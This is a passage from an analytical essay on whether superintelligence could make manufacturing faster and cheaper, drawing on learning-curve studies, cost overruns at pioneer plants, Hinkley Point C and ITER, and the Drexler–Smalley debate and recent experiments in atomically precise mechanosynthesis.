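The wartime results are not very firm. When Lafond and colleagues let each category of contract have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though the margins of error were wide. They also can't separate the effect of practice on the factory floor from that of research prompted by higher output. They cite a study of a chemical company that found costs followed output most closely for products on which the company had done specific research.

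The most famous wartime example is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship. Sixteen American shipyards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, and economists long treated the rapid fall in labour per ship as a textbook case of learning by doing. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used archival records to examine Calship, one of the largest yards. Its gains in output per worker were closely linked to more equipment per worker and to lower ship quality, measured by the probability that a hull would develop serious cracks. In the version published in 2001, Thompson reported that estimates of learning changed noticeably once he included the data on equipment.

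Some of the apparent gains from practice therefore came from investment in equipment, and some came from lower quality. The role of investment strengthens the case for machines building machines, since a superintelligence could supply equipment without waiting for shipbuilders to gain experience. Lower quality can distort the data, because a factory that tests less carefully will also seem to learn faster.

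In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) also checked whether the yards, like the makers of Fogbank, lost skills when workers left or production paused. He found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none.

### When parts depend on each other

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers an explanation of why costs follow a curve of this shape. Its model treats a product as a set of parts, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a part at random and tries new versions of it and of every part that depends on it. She keeps the change only if the total cost of those parts falls.

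Suppose first that the parts are independent, and that each new version has a random cost between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance that the new version is cheaper is also c, and when it is cheaper, it saves c/2 on average. The cost therefore falls by about c²/2 per attempt. After many attempts t, it is proportional to 1/t, so doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. Improvements get rarer as the part gets cheaper, because fewer of the possible versions would cost less.

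When each change affects d parts, including the one the inventor picked, the whole group has to get cheaper at once, which happens much less often. The cost then falls as

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. With γ = 1 and d = 3, the cost falls by about 21 per cent per doubling of attempts, close to Wright's figure. With d = 10 it falls by less than 7 per cent. In real designs some parts have more links than others, and the part that is slowest to improve eventually sets the pace for the whole product. If there is only one such bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly.

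*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, an empirical comparison of technologies, supports the idea that such links slow progress. Wind power may be an example. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, split the cost of solar and wind power into equipment and everything else, such as installation and permits. For solar, both have fallen by about 12 per cent a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm haven't fallen. They suggest that turbines got cheaper largely by getting bigger, which made them harder to install, whereas solar panels have stayed about the same size. If these trends continue, the cost of wind power can't fall below about $35 per megawatt-hour, however many turbines people build.

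The t in McNerney's formula counts attempts to improve the design, not units made. Cumulative output is a proxy for attempts because it is easier to measure. An AI that could reliably test changes by calculation could therefore double the number of attempts many times without building anything. McNerney and colleagues also say that "an intelligent designer should be able to do better" than random trials, and that γ depends partly on how good the inventors are.

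A better designer might also reduce the number of links between parts. With d = 3, a tenfold fall in cost takes about 1,000 times the starting number of attempts, while with d = 2 it takes about 100 times. But engineers often accept links because they save weight or space, so a simpler design might perform worse. Calculated attempts can also replace real ones only to the extent that the AI predicts the results accurately, which is much harder for a new chemical process than for a bracket.

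### Finding and removing defects

Costs also fall because fewer units fail. Chipmakers call the share of working chips the yield, and a simple model of it is

Y = e^(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. For a chip of one square centimetre, two defects per square centimetre give a yield of about 14 per cent, and 0.1 gives about 90 per cent. The factory spends the same on each wafer, the disc of silicon that holds the chips, so a working chip costs almost seven times less.

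Engineers raise the yield by tracing defects to their causes. They map the failed chips on each wafer, and a ring of failures near the edge might point to a particular machine. They cut open a few chips, adjust the machine and see whether the next wafers are better. A modern wafer typically takes two to three months to go through all the steps, so engineers may wait months to see the full effect of a fix, though they can test some fixes sooner by running wafers through only a few steps.

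An AI could probably do much of this with fewer chips. It could combine measurements from every machine and might identify a cause from three failures when engineers would need three hundred. It could also pass on each lesson immediately. Lafond and colleagues describe research on a car plant where lessons from one shift reached workers on another. But rival companies and countries may keep their lessons to themselves, as Atouife and Jenkins expect for electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. If four groups of manufacturers each make a quarter of the total and learn nothing from each other, each is two doublings of output behind a single group making the total. At a 20 per cent learning rate, their electrolysers cost about 56 per cent more.

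Analysis is much less useful for faults that haven't occurred yet. If a fault affects one unit in 10,000, a factory has to make about 30,000 units to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Studying the first thousand units more closely helps only if the fault leaves a trace in working units, such as a wire that is slightly too thin. Experience with the previous product may not help either. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of computer memory chips that found lessons carried over from one generation to the next in only two of seven cases.

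*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives a more general reason why rare problems matter. It defines experience as the set of situations in which the learner already knows what to do. Mistakes fall exponentially if all situations are about equally common, but they follow a power law, the shape of Wright's law, if there is a long tail of rare situations.

Suppose that the kth most common problem in a factory occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5), and that the factory permanently fixes each problem the first time it occurs. After n units, the rate of remaining problems is roughly proportional to n^(−1/3), so it falls by about 20 per cent with each doubling of output. A factory that has to see each problem ten times before fixing it has about twice the problem rate at any given output, but its rate falls by the same percentage per doubling. Learning perfectly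 from every failure therefore lowers the problem rate but doesn't make it fall faster with output. To make it fall faster, the factory has to foresee problems.

### A steeper curve or more doublings

Superintelligence could make a product ten times cheaper through learning in two ways. It could steepen the learning curve, and if it doubled the learning rate from 20 to 40 per cent, the product would need only about 23 times its starting output. Or the learning rate could stay at 20 per cent while AI-run factories reached the required 1,280 times the starting output much sooner. For small products such as chips, the second way might be nearly as good as the first, because 1,280 times a small quantity is still small. Nobody would build 1,280 times as many power stations, so only a steeper curve could make them ten times cheaper through learning.

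Superintelligence would probably do some of both, and steepen the curve most at the start, when problems are common and easy to trace. Once the remaining problems are rare, there is less data to analyze, so better analysis helps less and output matters more.

Factory records could show which effect dominates. Researchers would compare plants that make the same product with and without AI running the process, and plot hours, materials and yield against cumulative output. If the AI-run plants' costs fell more with each doubling of output, their learning curve would be steeper. If their costs started lower but fell at the same rate, AI would have improved the design without changing how much the plant learned from each doubling. If both groups followed the same curve but the AI-run plants moved along it sooner, AI would only have sped up production. Researchers could also trace each saving to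 its source, as *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* does for solar power, and ask whether anyone could have found it before production started.

Slowing growth in solar installations is already testing whether cost depends on output or time, whereas a superintelligence would be expected to speed output up. Annual installations grew by 93 per cent in 2023 but by only 16 per cent in 2025. If they stayed at about 700 GW a year, the next doubling of total capacity would take more than four years. With a 26 per cent learning rate, Wright's law then predicts that module costs would fall by about 9 per cent in the first year and by less each year after that, while Moore's law predicts a steady fall of 12 per cent a year. Prices are noisy, and rose by 9 per cent in 2025, so it will take several years to tell which prediction is better.

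## First-of-a-kind projects: cost overruns and delays

Wright's law predicts how cost falls after the first unit, but somebody has to build that unit and get it working. A first-of-a-kind project, the first full-scale plant or machine of its design, is a separate obstacle because it joins parts that nobody has run together at that size. Laboratory tests can show that each part works, but usually not whether a pump will clog after three weeks on the real raw material or whether heat from one part of the plant will disrupt the next. Because a full-scale plant is so expensive, its owners normally build one and repair it until it works or they give up.

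### What happened to 44 pioneer plants

The most detailed evidence on first-of-a-kind process plants comes from an old study by the American research organisation RAND, *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981). It used confidential records from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada. Most of the plants used some technology that nobody had run commercially. The companies helped choose the plants, but RAND asked them not to pick any just because it had gone badly.

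The researchers compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with their final costs, after removing the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and changes in what the owner wanted to produce. Estimates averaged 49 per cent of the final cost during research, 78 per cent by the end of project planning and 93 per cent when engineers had nearly finished the design. Companies commonly expected early estimates to be wrong by up to 40 per cent in either direction, but nearly all the errors were underestimates. Many people in the industry blamed inflation, regulators and bad luck, but these together explained only about a quarter of the average underestimate.

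Merrow and colleagues fitted this formula to the data:

estimate ÷ final cost = 1.12 − 0.0030N − 0.021I − 0.011K + 0.0011D − 0.040P

N is the percentage of the investment spent on commercially unproven technology. I is a rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble impurities caused during development, and K is the number of linked steps in the plant. D is the percentage of three minor cost items that the estimate included. P measures how incomplete the engineering and site plans are, from 2 (complete) to 8 (nothing done). If the process is still in research, the last coefficient is 0.064 instead of 0.040.

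Suppose a six-step plant has half its investment in unproven technology, an impurity score of 2, and one of the three minor items in its estimate. If its cost is estimated during research, with P at 7, the formula gives a ratio of estimated to actual cost of 0.45, so the plant would cost about 2.2 times the estimate. With a process proven at near-commercial scale and complete plans, the ratio is 0.82, and the plant would cost about 22 per cent more than estimated. Without unproven technology or impurities, that second estimate would be almost exactly right. The formula accounts for 83 per cent of the variation in the plants studied, though Merrow and colleagues warn against assuming that the same coefficients hold elsewhere.

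Many of the plants also produced less than planned. Owners usually assume that a plant will produce 85 to 95 per cent of its design capacity. Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 were still below 85 per cent in the second six months after start-up, and nearly a quarter produced half their capacity or less. Nine plants with no new steps averaged 94 per cent, and the others averaged 66 per cent. Each new step lowered output by about 10 percentage points. The number of new steps predicted output better than their share of the plant, probably because the steps form a chain and a failure in one can stop them all.

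The source of a plant's heat and mass balances also predicted its performance, which bears on how far reasoning can replace experience. These balances are equations for the energy and material that enter and leave each step, and engineers use them to choose the size of equipment. Engineers can take them from an earlier plant or calculate them from theory. Other things being equal, output as a share of capacity was about 33 percentage points lower when the balances all came from theory than when they all came from earlier plants. Superintelligence would calculate much better than engineers did in the 1970s. But plants that handled solids, whose behaviour Merrow and colleagues suspected theory described poorly, averaged 49 per cent of capacity, against 84 per cent for those that handled liquids and gases.

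### Large projects in general

Projects with little new technology run over budget too. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has collected the results of more than 16,000 of them. His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that just under half kept to their budget and about 8.5 per cent kept to both budget and schedule. Only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits, according to Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*. The data cover only projects whose records Flyvbjerg could obtain, so the shares may differ somewhat for projects in general.

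Lewis Lin's *The sobering reality of project cost overruns* lists average overruns by project type, taken from Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book *How Big Things Get Done*. Nuclear waste storage had the highest, at 238 per cent, followed by the Olympic Games. Nuclear power stations averaged 120 per cent. Solar farms had the lowest, at about 1 per cent, followed by power lines at 8 per cent and wind farms at 13 per cent.

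A few very large overruns can raise the average for all projects. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes the book's figures for computing projects, 18 per cent of which ran more than 50 per cent over budget, with an average overrun of 447 per cent. Those projects alone add about 80 percentage points to the average overrun for all computing projects. The book puts that average at 73 per cent, so the remaining projects must have come in slightly under budget on average.

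Highways need little new technology, yet ENR's *Study* reports an average overrun of 24 per cent for them. This figure roughly measures how much ordinary planning and construction problems add to costs, apart from any new technology. According to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021), the pattern changed little between 1927 and 2013. People seem to have been bad at learning from earlier overruns, or had little reason to, since a low estimate helps a project win approval.

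### Hinkley Point C and ITER

Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in the west of England, will have two reactors of a European design called the EPR. In 2007 the head of EDF Energy, the British arm of the French power company EDF, said the company would switch on its first British nuclear plant before Christmas 2017. Builders poured the first concrete only in 2017 (Watts, *Hinkley Point C Is Late*, 2026). When EDF committed to the project in 2016, it expected to spend £18 billion in 2015 prices and start producing power in 2025. It now expects to start in 2030 and spend £35 billion in the same prices (Infobae, *EDF ganó un 26,6% menos en 2025*, 2026). The £35 billion is almost £49 billion in today's prices (Financial Times, *EDF pushes back Hinkley Point C start-up by another year*, 2026).

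Hinkley follows earlier EPRs in Finland and France. Finland's was due to open in 2009 and began regular production in 2023, and France's was due in 2012 and first supplied power in December 2024. Merrow and colleagues expected later plants to do much better than the first, but only if their builders waited for the first to run, passed on what they learned and avoided unnecessary changes. EDF committed to Hinkley before any EPR was operating. By its own count, it then had to make about 7,000 design changes to meet British rules, which required 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete.

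Britain's next nuclear station, Sizewell C, will copy Hinkley's design to reduce the risk. The Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by British members of parliament, notes that nobody has delivered a comparable station on time and on budget.

Reactors have generally become more expensive as companies built more of them, and Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined why in a 2020 article in *Joule*. In the United States, later plants cost more than the first even when they shared a standard design. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from spending outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. At recent plants, workers' productivity was up to 13 times lower than the industry expected.

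ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that 35 countries are building in southern France, is a much newer kind of machine. It should produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating. In 2006 the partners expected construction to cost roughly €5 billion. Estimates had passed €20 billion before the latest delay, which adds about €5 billion, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*. The total is uncertain because the partners mostly contribute components instead of cash.

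When construction began in 2010, ITER was due to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2018. In 2016 its council moved the date to 2025. The current plan is to start experiments in 2034 and fuse deuterium in 2035. *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (World Nuclear News, 2026) also gives the 2035 date. Part of this delay comes from a change of plan, since the 2025 milestone was only a brief low-power test and the machine will now be more complete when it starts. Operation with both deuterium and tritium, ITER's full fuel, has slipped by less, from 2035 to 2039.

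One cause of ITER's delay was unforeseen cracking in the cooling pipes of its thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the very cold magnets. A leak test revealed the problem in late 2021. Chlorine left over from silver-plating had combined with stresses from bending and welding to crack the steel up to 2.2 mm deep. ITER decided to replace all 23 km of the pipes, and workers had to lift out a section of the reactor that they had already installed.

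Later work has gone better. Europe spent 16 years making its five sections of the reactor's steel vessel but delivered all five in the last two years. By July 2026, crews had installed the sixth of nine larger modules, almost six months early (World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026)).

### The arithmetic of novelty

Suppose a machine has 20 new subsystems, each with a 90 per cent chance of working first time. If the chances are independent, the chance that all 20 work first time is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If each subsystem has a 99 per cent chance, the figure is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. For the whole machine to have a 90 per cent chance of working first time, each subsystem would need a chance of about 99.5 per cent.

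The more parts a machine has, the more reliable each must be for the same chance that none fails. ITER counts one million components in its reactor. For a 90 per cent chance that none of them fails at first, each would need a failure probability of about one in ten million. However, most of these parts are ordinary ones with long records, and many could fail without stopping the reactor.

Real subsystems are rarely independent. If one mistaken assumption, such as the strength of a steel, would make all 20 fail together, the chance that all 20 work could be as high as 90 per cent.

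Interactions between subsystems lower the chance of success. Twenty subsystems form 190 pairs, and a pair can cause trouble even when both members work alone. If each pair independently has a 99 per cent chance of working together, the chance that all 190 do is about 0.15. If each subsystem also has a 99 per cent chance of working alone, the chance that all twenty do is 0.82, and the chance that the whole machine works is about 0.12. Subsystems that were each 90 per cent reliable would give the same result if there were no interaction failures, so a tenfold improvement in every part could be cancelled by problems in the connections. The real odds would be better, because most pairs in a real machine don't interact.

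A plant that fails at first start-up seldom has to be rebuilt from scratch. If each of its 20 subsystems has a 90 per cent chance of working, two will fail on average, and engineers can often fix them in place. The delay depends on when the faults appear. If a fault in the first step stops the plant, engineers won't discover a fault in the fifth until they have fixed the first.

### Which causes better thinking could remove

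An overrun is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so perfect forecasts would eliminate overruns without making any plant cheaper or quicker to build. Better forecasts would still help people choose projects. A superhuman estimator should avoid the optimism that comes from inexperience, but it might still face pressure to please. In several of the RAND cases, managers rejected estimates as too high, and the reduced estimates were less accurate than the originals.

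Incomplete drawings should be the easiest cause to remove. Merrow and colleagues found that owners who saved time or money on early planning almost never benefited, and that several of the longest delays were at plants whose owners had hurried at the start. If an AI could do a year of planning in a day, owners would have little reason to skip it. Coordination should also improve. A manager who knew where every worker, crane and pipe was could avoid much of the waiting that makes workers on nuclear sites so unproductive.

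The RAND plants give a rough idea of how much time this might save. On average they took 25 months for research, 14 for planning, 20 for engineering, 24 for construction and 7 for start-up, or 90 months in all if the stages follow one another. Instant planning and engineering would cut the total to 56 months. If research were also instant, which would require doing without experiments, the total would fall to 31 months, about a third of the original. The real savings would be smaller because the stages overlapped, unless better design also made the plants quicker to build.

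Unexpected interactions are harder to judge. Metallurgists had known for decades that chlorine compounds can crack stainless steel under stress, so a designer who checked every combination of materials and manufacturing steps might have caught ITER's problem on paper. A cheap test could have shown that the plating process left chlorine behind, which the designer would also have needed to know. Some problems at the RAND plants looked just as obvious afterwards. But even a very thorough check would miss a problem whose mechanism nobody had recorded, as may happen with entirely new materials.

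Thinking alone would help less with ground conditions, regulation, politics and waits for parts. In 2019 EDF blamed part of Hinkley's rising cost on difficult ground. More boreholes would have reduced that risk, but drilling them is physical work. A large reactor vessel needs huge steel forgings that only a few presses in the world can make, and a new press takes years to build. ITER's members divided the manufacturing so that each would gain experience, which is a sensible political aim but makes coordination harder. A better manager couldn't have changed this without the members' consent.

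These outside causes may matter more for public megaprojects than the RAND figures suggest. The RAND plants were private and cost $175 million on average in 1980 dollars. The study also counted regulations as an outside cause only when they changed after an estimate, so it left out the cost of rules that companies already knew about.

### Small units and machines that need their full size

Builders can avoid much of this trouble by making something small many times. This is probably why solar farms, which consist of thousands of identical panels, have the smallest overruns in Flyvbjerg's data. SpaceX's first rocket, the small Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008, and the company could afford the failures because each rocket was cheap.

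Suppose a small machine has 20 new subsystems, each with a 90 per cent chance of working first time. It takes a month to build, and each failed machine reveals one fault, which the builders then fix for good. The design has about a 96 per cent chance of containing four faults or fewer, so five machines in five months would normally be enough. A superintelligence could shorten this by finding several faults from one failure. If the same machine took four years to build, five attempts would take 20 years, so to avoid that delay its builders would have to find the faults in advance or repair them in place.

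A small model of a large plant doesn't give the same protection. Merrow and colleagues found that a process could not be treated as proven just because it had run in a pilot plant, and they advised that a demonstration should use equipment of the same size as the commercial plant. Starting small works for solar panels because the small unit is the final product. The factory that makes the units may still be a difficult project. The Swedish battery company Northvolt designed its first factory to make 16 GWh of cells a year, but it made less than 1 per cent of that in 2023 and went bankrupt in 2025.

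Some machines also work only above a certain size. ITER is large partly because a bigger plasma holds its heat longer. Designers can sometimes reduce the minimum size. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, is using stronger magnets to build a reactor with about a fortieth of ITER's plasma volume. If the reactor works, it will show that much of ITER's size was due to the magnets available when engineers designed it.

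A dam that crosses only half a valley holds back no water, whatever it is made of. Dam builders can test the materials, simulate the whole structure and learn from earlier dams, but a dam first bears its full load when the reservoir fills.

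## Nanotechnology: designs on paper and the path to a first machine

Unlike a dam, a molecular machine would be so small that losing a thousand prototypes would cost almost nothing, but nobody has the tools to make the first one. Atomically precise manufacturing means using nanoscale machinery to make products by placing molecules or atoms in chosen positions. Drexler's *Nanosystems* brought it to the stage "shown on paper" in 1992, and how far that is from a working machine depends mostly on how many tests are needed to get there.

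### What Drexler designed

Drexler's factory is a production line at the scale of molecules. Belts carry small reactive molecules to arms, and each arm presses its molecule against a growing part at a chosen spot, where a bond forms. In this step, which Drexler calls mechanosynthesis, the position of the molecules determines which reaction happens, whereas molecules in a chemist's flask collide at random. Larger machines then join the parts into bigger parts until the product is large enough to hold.

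He wanted the gears, bearings and arms to be made of diamond-like solids, in which strong bonds tie every atom to its neighbours, because heat makes everything at this scale shake. A part held with stiffness s at temperature T strays from its place by a typical distance of

σ = √(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres. The chance that it is more than 0.1 nanometres out along a given line, which is two-thirds of the distance between bonded carbon atoms, is about one in a million. If the arm is ten times softer, the chance is about one in eight.

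Small machines can also work very fast. An arm a million times shorter than a factory robot's, moving at the same speed, makes a million times as many strokes a second. According to figures from *Nanosystems* listed by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the subject around 2015, each device would perform more than a million operations a second. A factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and the production system could double its stock of equipment in the same time.

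The figures are at least consistent with each other. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom and each arm performs a million operations per second, making the kilogram in 10,000 seconds takes 5 × 10¹⁵ arms. Drexler's arm has about 4 million atoms, so together the arms would weigh about 0.4 grams. If they were a thousand times slower, the same output would take a thousand times as many arms, weighing about 400 grams.

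All of this is calculation, some of it based on physics that engineers use daily, such as the strength of diamond and the size of thermal vibrations. The figures for output, error rate and doubling time also assume that many reactions work as computed, millions of times a second, inside a machine of which nobody has built any part. In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) judged that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real devices turn out slower and weaker, but found only a handful of relevant experiments.

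### The argument with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, he argued that a machine placing single atoms would need a finger for every atom near the reaction. Fingers are made of atoms too, so there would be no room for them all (the "fat fingers" problem), and the atoms would stick to them (the "sticky fingers" problem). Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, collects their later letters.

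Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, work without fingers too, as do enzymes. Smalley answered that a larger building block has more atoms to control, so it would need even more fingers. He had some reason to attack the broader idea, since Drexler had written in his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow.

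Smalley then wrote that an assembler using something like an enzyme would need water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern industry. His claim that enzymes need water was too strong, since chemists at MIT had shown in the 1980s that some work in nearly dry organic solvents. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes. Belts and arms would do the job that solvent and random motion do in a flask, and atoms bound next to the reaction site could imitate the helpful effects of a solvent.

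Smalley also asked how such a machine would detect errors and replace damaged parts. Drexler said these were systems engineering problems, which factories already solve with computers and spare capacity.

The last disagreement was about control. Drexler held that holding reactants in the right position prevents most unwanted reactions, because the wrong molecules never meet. With suitable reactants, each step could be as reliable as a switching operation in a computer. In one of his examples, an arm holds a tool with a carbon atom attached by a double bond. The arm pushes the atom into a strained pair of carbon atoms on the workpiece, where it bonds, then twists the tool 90 degrees to break half of the double bond and pulls to break the other half. Smalley agreed that pushing molecules together causes reactions, but said most would be the wrong ones, because the intended reaction requires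 the atoms to move together along one path among a great many. He expected the reactions that work reliably to form "a very, very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, but neither man could settle the question of control without experiments. A US National Academies committee reached much the same position in *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review that Congress had requested. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations. But it concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments. The British Royal Society had been more dismissive, saying that it had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible.

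### What experimenters have done

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface through a tiny electric current, to drag 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM" on cold nickel. It took 22 hours, or about 38 minutes an atom. The atoms stuck only weakly to the metal, so moving them was more like sliding them than making bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group pressed a tip into a silicon surface at 78 kelvin, pulled out one chosen atom and put one back, using only mechanical force.

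Work on diamond went much worse. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group led by Freitas and Merkle that planned to reach large-scale parallel assembly by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all its members were theorists. Its one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, worked on diamond for ten months and got only a few blurred images of the surface. When a microscope's tip loses its sharp end on silicon, researchers can restore it by gently pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. Moriarty turned to silicon and built a mechanical switch a few atoms wide.

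The theorists' own simulations also raised doubts about a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. In one study, the pair tended to come away with the tool when it was pulled back, and this happened in four out of five simulations with a germanium-based tool. A later study that simulated the motion with a more advanced method found that the tool worked every time. Nobody has tried it in a laboratory.

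The newest work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company descended from Nanofactory Corporation. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of the company's scientists, describes the first step. The team deposits a molecule with a germanium atom at its centre and four short arms on a silicon surface. Three arms can bond to the surface, and the fourth points up. Activating the molecule exposes one carbon atom with two hydrogens, about the smallest useful load of carbon. The microscope then moves the workpiece against tools standing on a surface, the reverse of the usual arrangement. A laboratory can therefore use many identical tools of known structure and switch to a fresh one when one is used up, which should avoid much of the tip repair that slowed the Nottingham team.

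In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* that they had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, singly and in patterns. They added more pairs on top to make polyynes, chains of carbon atoms with alternating single and triple bonds. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reported adding carbon atoms to clean silicon and removing silicon atoms from it. Removing atoms could let a builder correct mistakes. The work takes place in a very high vacuum and mostly at 4 kelvin, though *Teaching Atoms to Bond* notes that the team also removed atoms in patterns at 77 kelvin.

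Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* presents these papers as the beginning of an experimental answer to Smalley. They do count against his claim that precise positional chemistry needs a liquid, since the microscope contains none. But his short list is still short, and the results come from one company's preprints. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, by the same scientist, calls them the first instances of mechanosynthesis that adds or removes atoms. Whether they are the first depends on the definition of mechanosynthesis, because the Japanese group had removed and replaced silicon atoms by mechanical force 23 years earlier.

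The largest structures that experimenters have arranged atom by atom are flat. In 2016 a Dutch group positioned gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms on copper to store about 8,000 bits, which software could rewrite automatically. The Canadian company has built a chain upwards from a surface. One of the gear assemblies designed along Drexler's lines has about 3,500 atoms. If each operation adds two atoms, building that gear would take about 1,750 operations, and the error rate would have to be below about one in 2,500 for an even chance of finishing without a mistake. Drexler's arm, with 4 million atoms, would need an error rate below about one in three million. Demonstrating a reaction a few hundred times can't establish error rates that low.

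### The machine that has to exist first

The arms that would build diamond-like parts are themselves diamond-like parts, so someone has to make the first arm without one. This is called the bootstrapping problem.

A microscope that placed two carbon atoms a minute, day and night, without errors would need nearly four years to build Drexler's arm. But *Nanosystems* was meant to show what a class of machines could do, and the easiest machine to build first may look very different. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to their book, mention a later sketch of a similar arm with only 2,596 atoms, which the same microscope could build in less than a day. That arm would still need tools at its tip, a supply of reactive molecules and something to steer it. The microscope might have to provide all three at first, leaving the arm dependent on a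 large machine for some time.

Early machinists faced a similar problem, since they cut the parts of more accurate lathes on less accurate ones. Molecular builders have an advantage because atoms bond at definite distances, so a placement is either right or wrong. A tool that is out by a small fraction of a bond length can still make a part with no error, and the next generation of tools doesn't inherit its imprecision. Ribosomes, for example, are soft and constantly shaking, but they nearly always join amino acids, the links in a protein chain, in the correct order.

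In 2008 Freitas and Merkle calculated that a closed set of nine kinds of tool tip, supplied with simple gases, could build diamond surfaces, recharge one another and make more of all nine, using 65 reaction sequences. So even if Smalley is right that few reactions are reliable, those few might be enough if they include the right ones. Rintamaki found no published experiment that followed up the scheme.

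### Proteins or probes

Building with microscope tips is called the hard route. The soft route starts with molecules that fold or assemble themselves in water, such as proteins and DNA. Of the experts Open Philanthropy interviewed, Drexler, the physicist Richard Jones and the neurotechnologist Adam Marblestone preferred the soft route, and Moriarty preferred the hard one.

The soft route's great strength is that it can make objects in huge numbers. A microscope makes one object at a time, while a milligram of an average-sized protein contains about 10¹⁶ copies, more than all the arms in the one-kilogram example. Its weakness is that proteins are not very stiff. Mostly weak forces hold a folded protein in shape, and diamond is at least a hundred times stiffer. At room temperature, a protein arm will often be as soft as the arm in the earlier ten-times-softer case, where one placement in eight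 is badly off target. Cooling would help, as it does for the microscopes, but the water around the protein would freeze.

In the 2003 letters, Drexler answered that builders could go in stages. Self-assembled machines working in solution would give them limited control over where reactions happen. The builders would use that control to make stiffer machines, which would offer more control, and so on until the machines no longer needed the liquid. Cells already do a little of this, because proteins help lay down hard mineral in bone. Jones likes the soft route but doubted that anyone could get from soft systems to hard ones. titotal asks why a wobbling biological machine would hold a reactive tool better than a computer-controlled microscope can, and how it would stop two such tools from sticking together.

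The two routes could be combined, with self-assembly supplying large numbers of identical tools and a microscope doing the precise work. The Canadian company's method already mixes the two in this way, since chemists make the tool molecules in bulk and the molecules attach themselves to the surface.

Bacterial ribosomes, which have about 55 proteins, will assemble themselves in a test tube. But a committee of the National Academies pointed out that simple self-assembly also has no step that corrects errors, so the share of products without a fault eventually becomes negligible as the number of parts grows. Cells and factories avoid this by sorting good parts from bad at each stage, and a builder on the soft route would have to do the same.

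Drexler proposed the soft route in 1981, but for forty years the obstacle was that nobody could reliably design a protein. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, on his newsletter AI Prospects, he writes that learned models have removed this obstacle, but that "the chain of required developments remains long", running from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to set the pace. He also considers the whole subject less important than it might seem, since AI-driven robotics and ordinary factories would bring broadly similar changes.

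### Could a superintelligence skip most of the tests?

Yudkowsky and Soares take biology as proof that nanotechnology is possible. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide that copy themselves in less than a day, and their ribosomes can make almost any protein they are given instructions for. Evolution reaches only designs in which each small change is useful on its own. A molecular arm is useless until it is complete, so cells might never evolve one even if a good designer could make it easily. A superintelligence could use ribosomes to make proteins, use the proteins to make stronger tools, and continue from there. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as mostly a thinking problem, and their best guess is that the testing would not take long.

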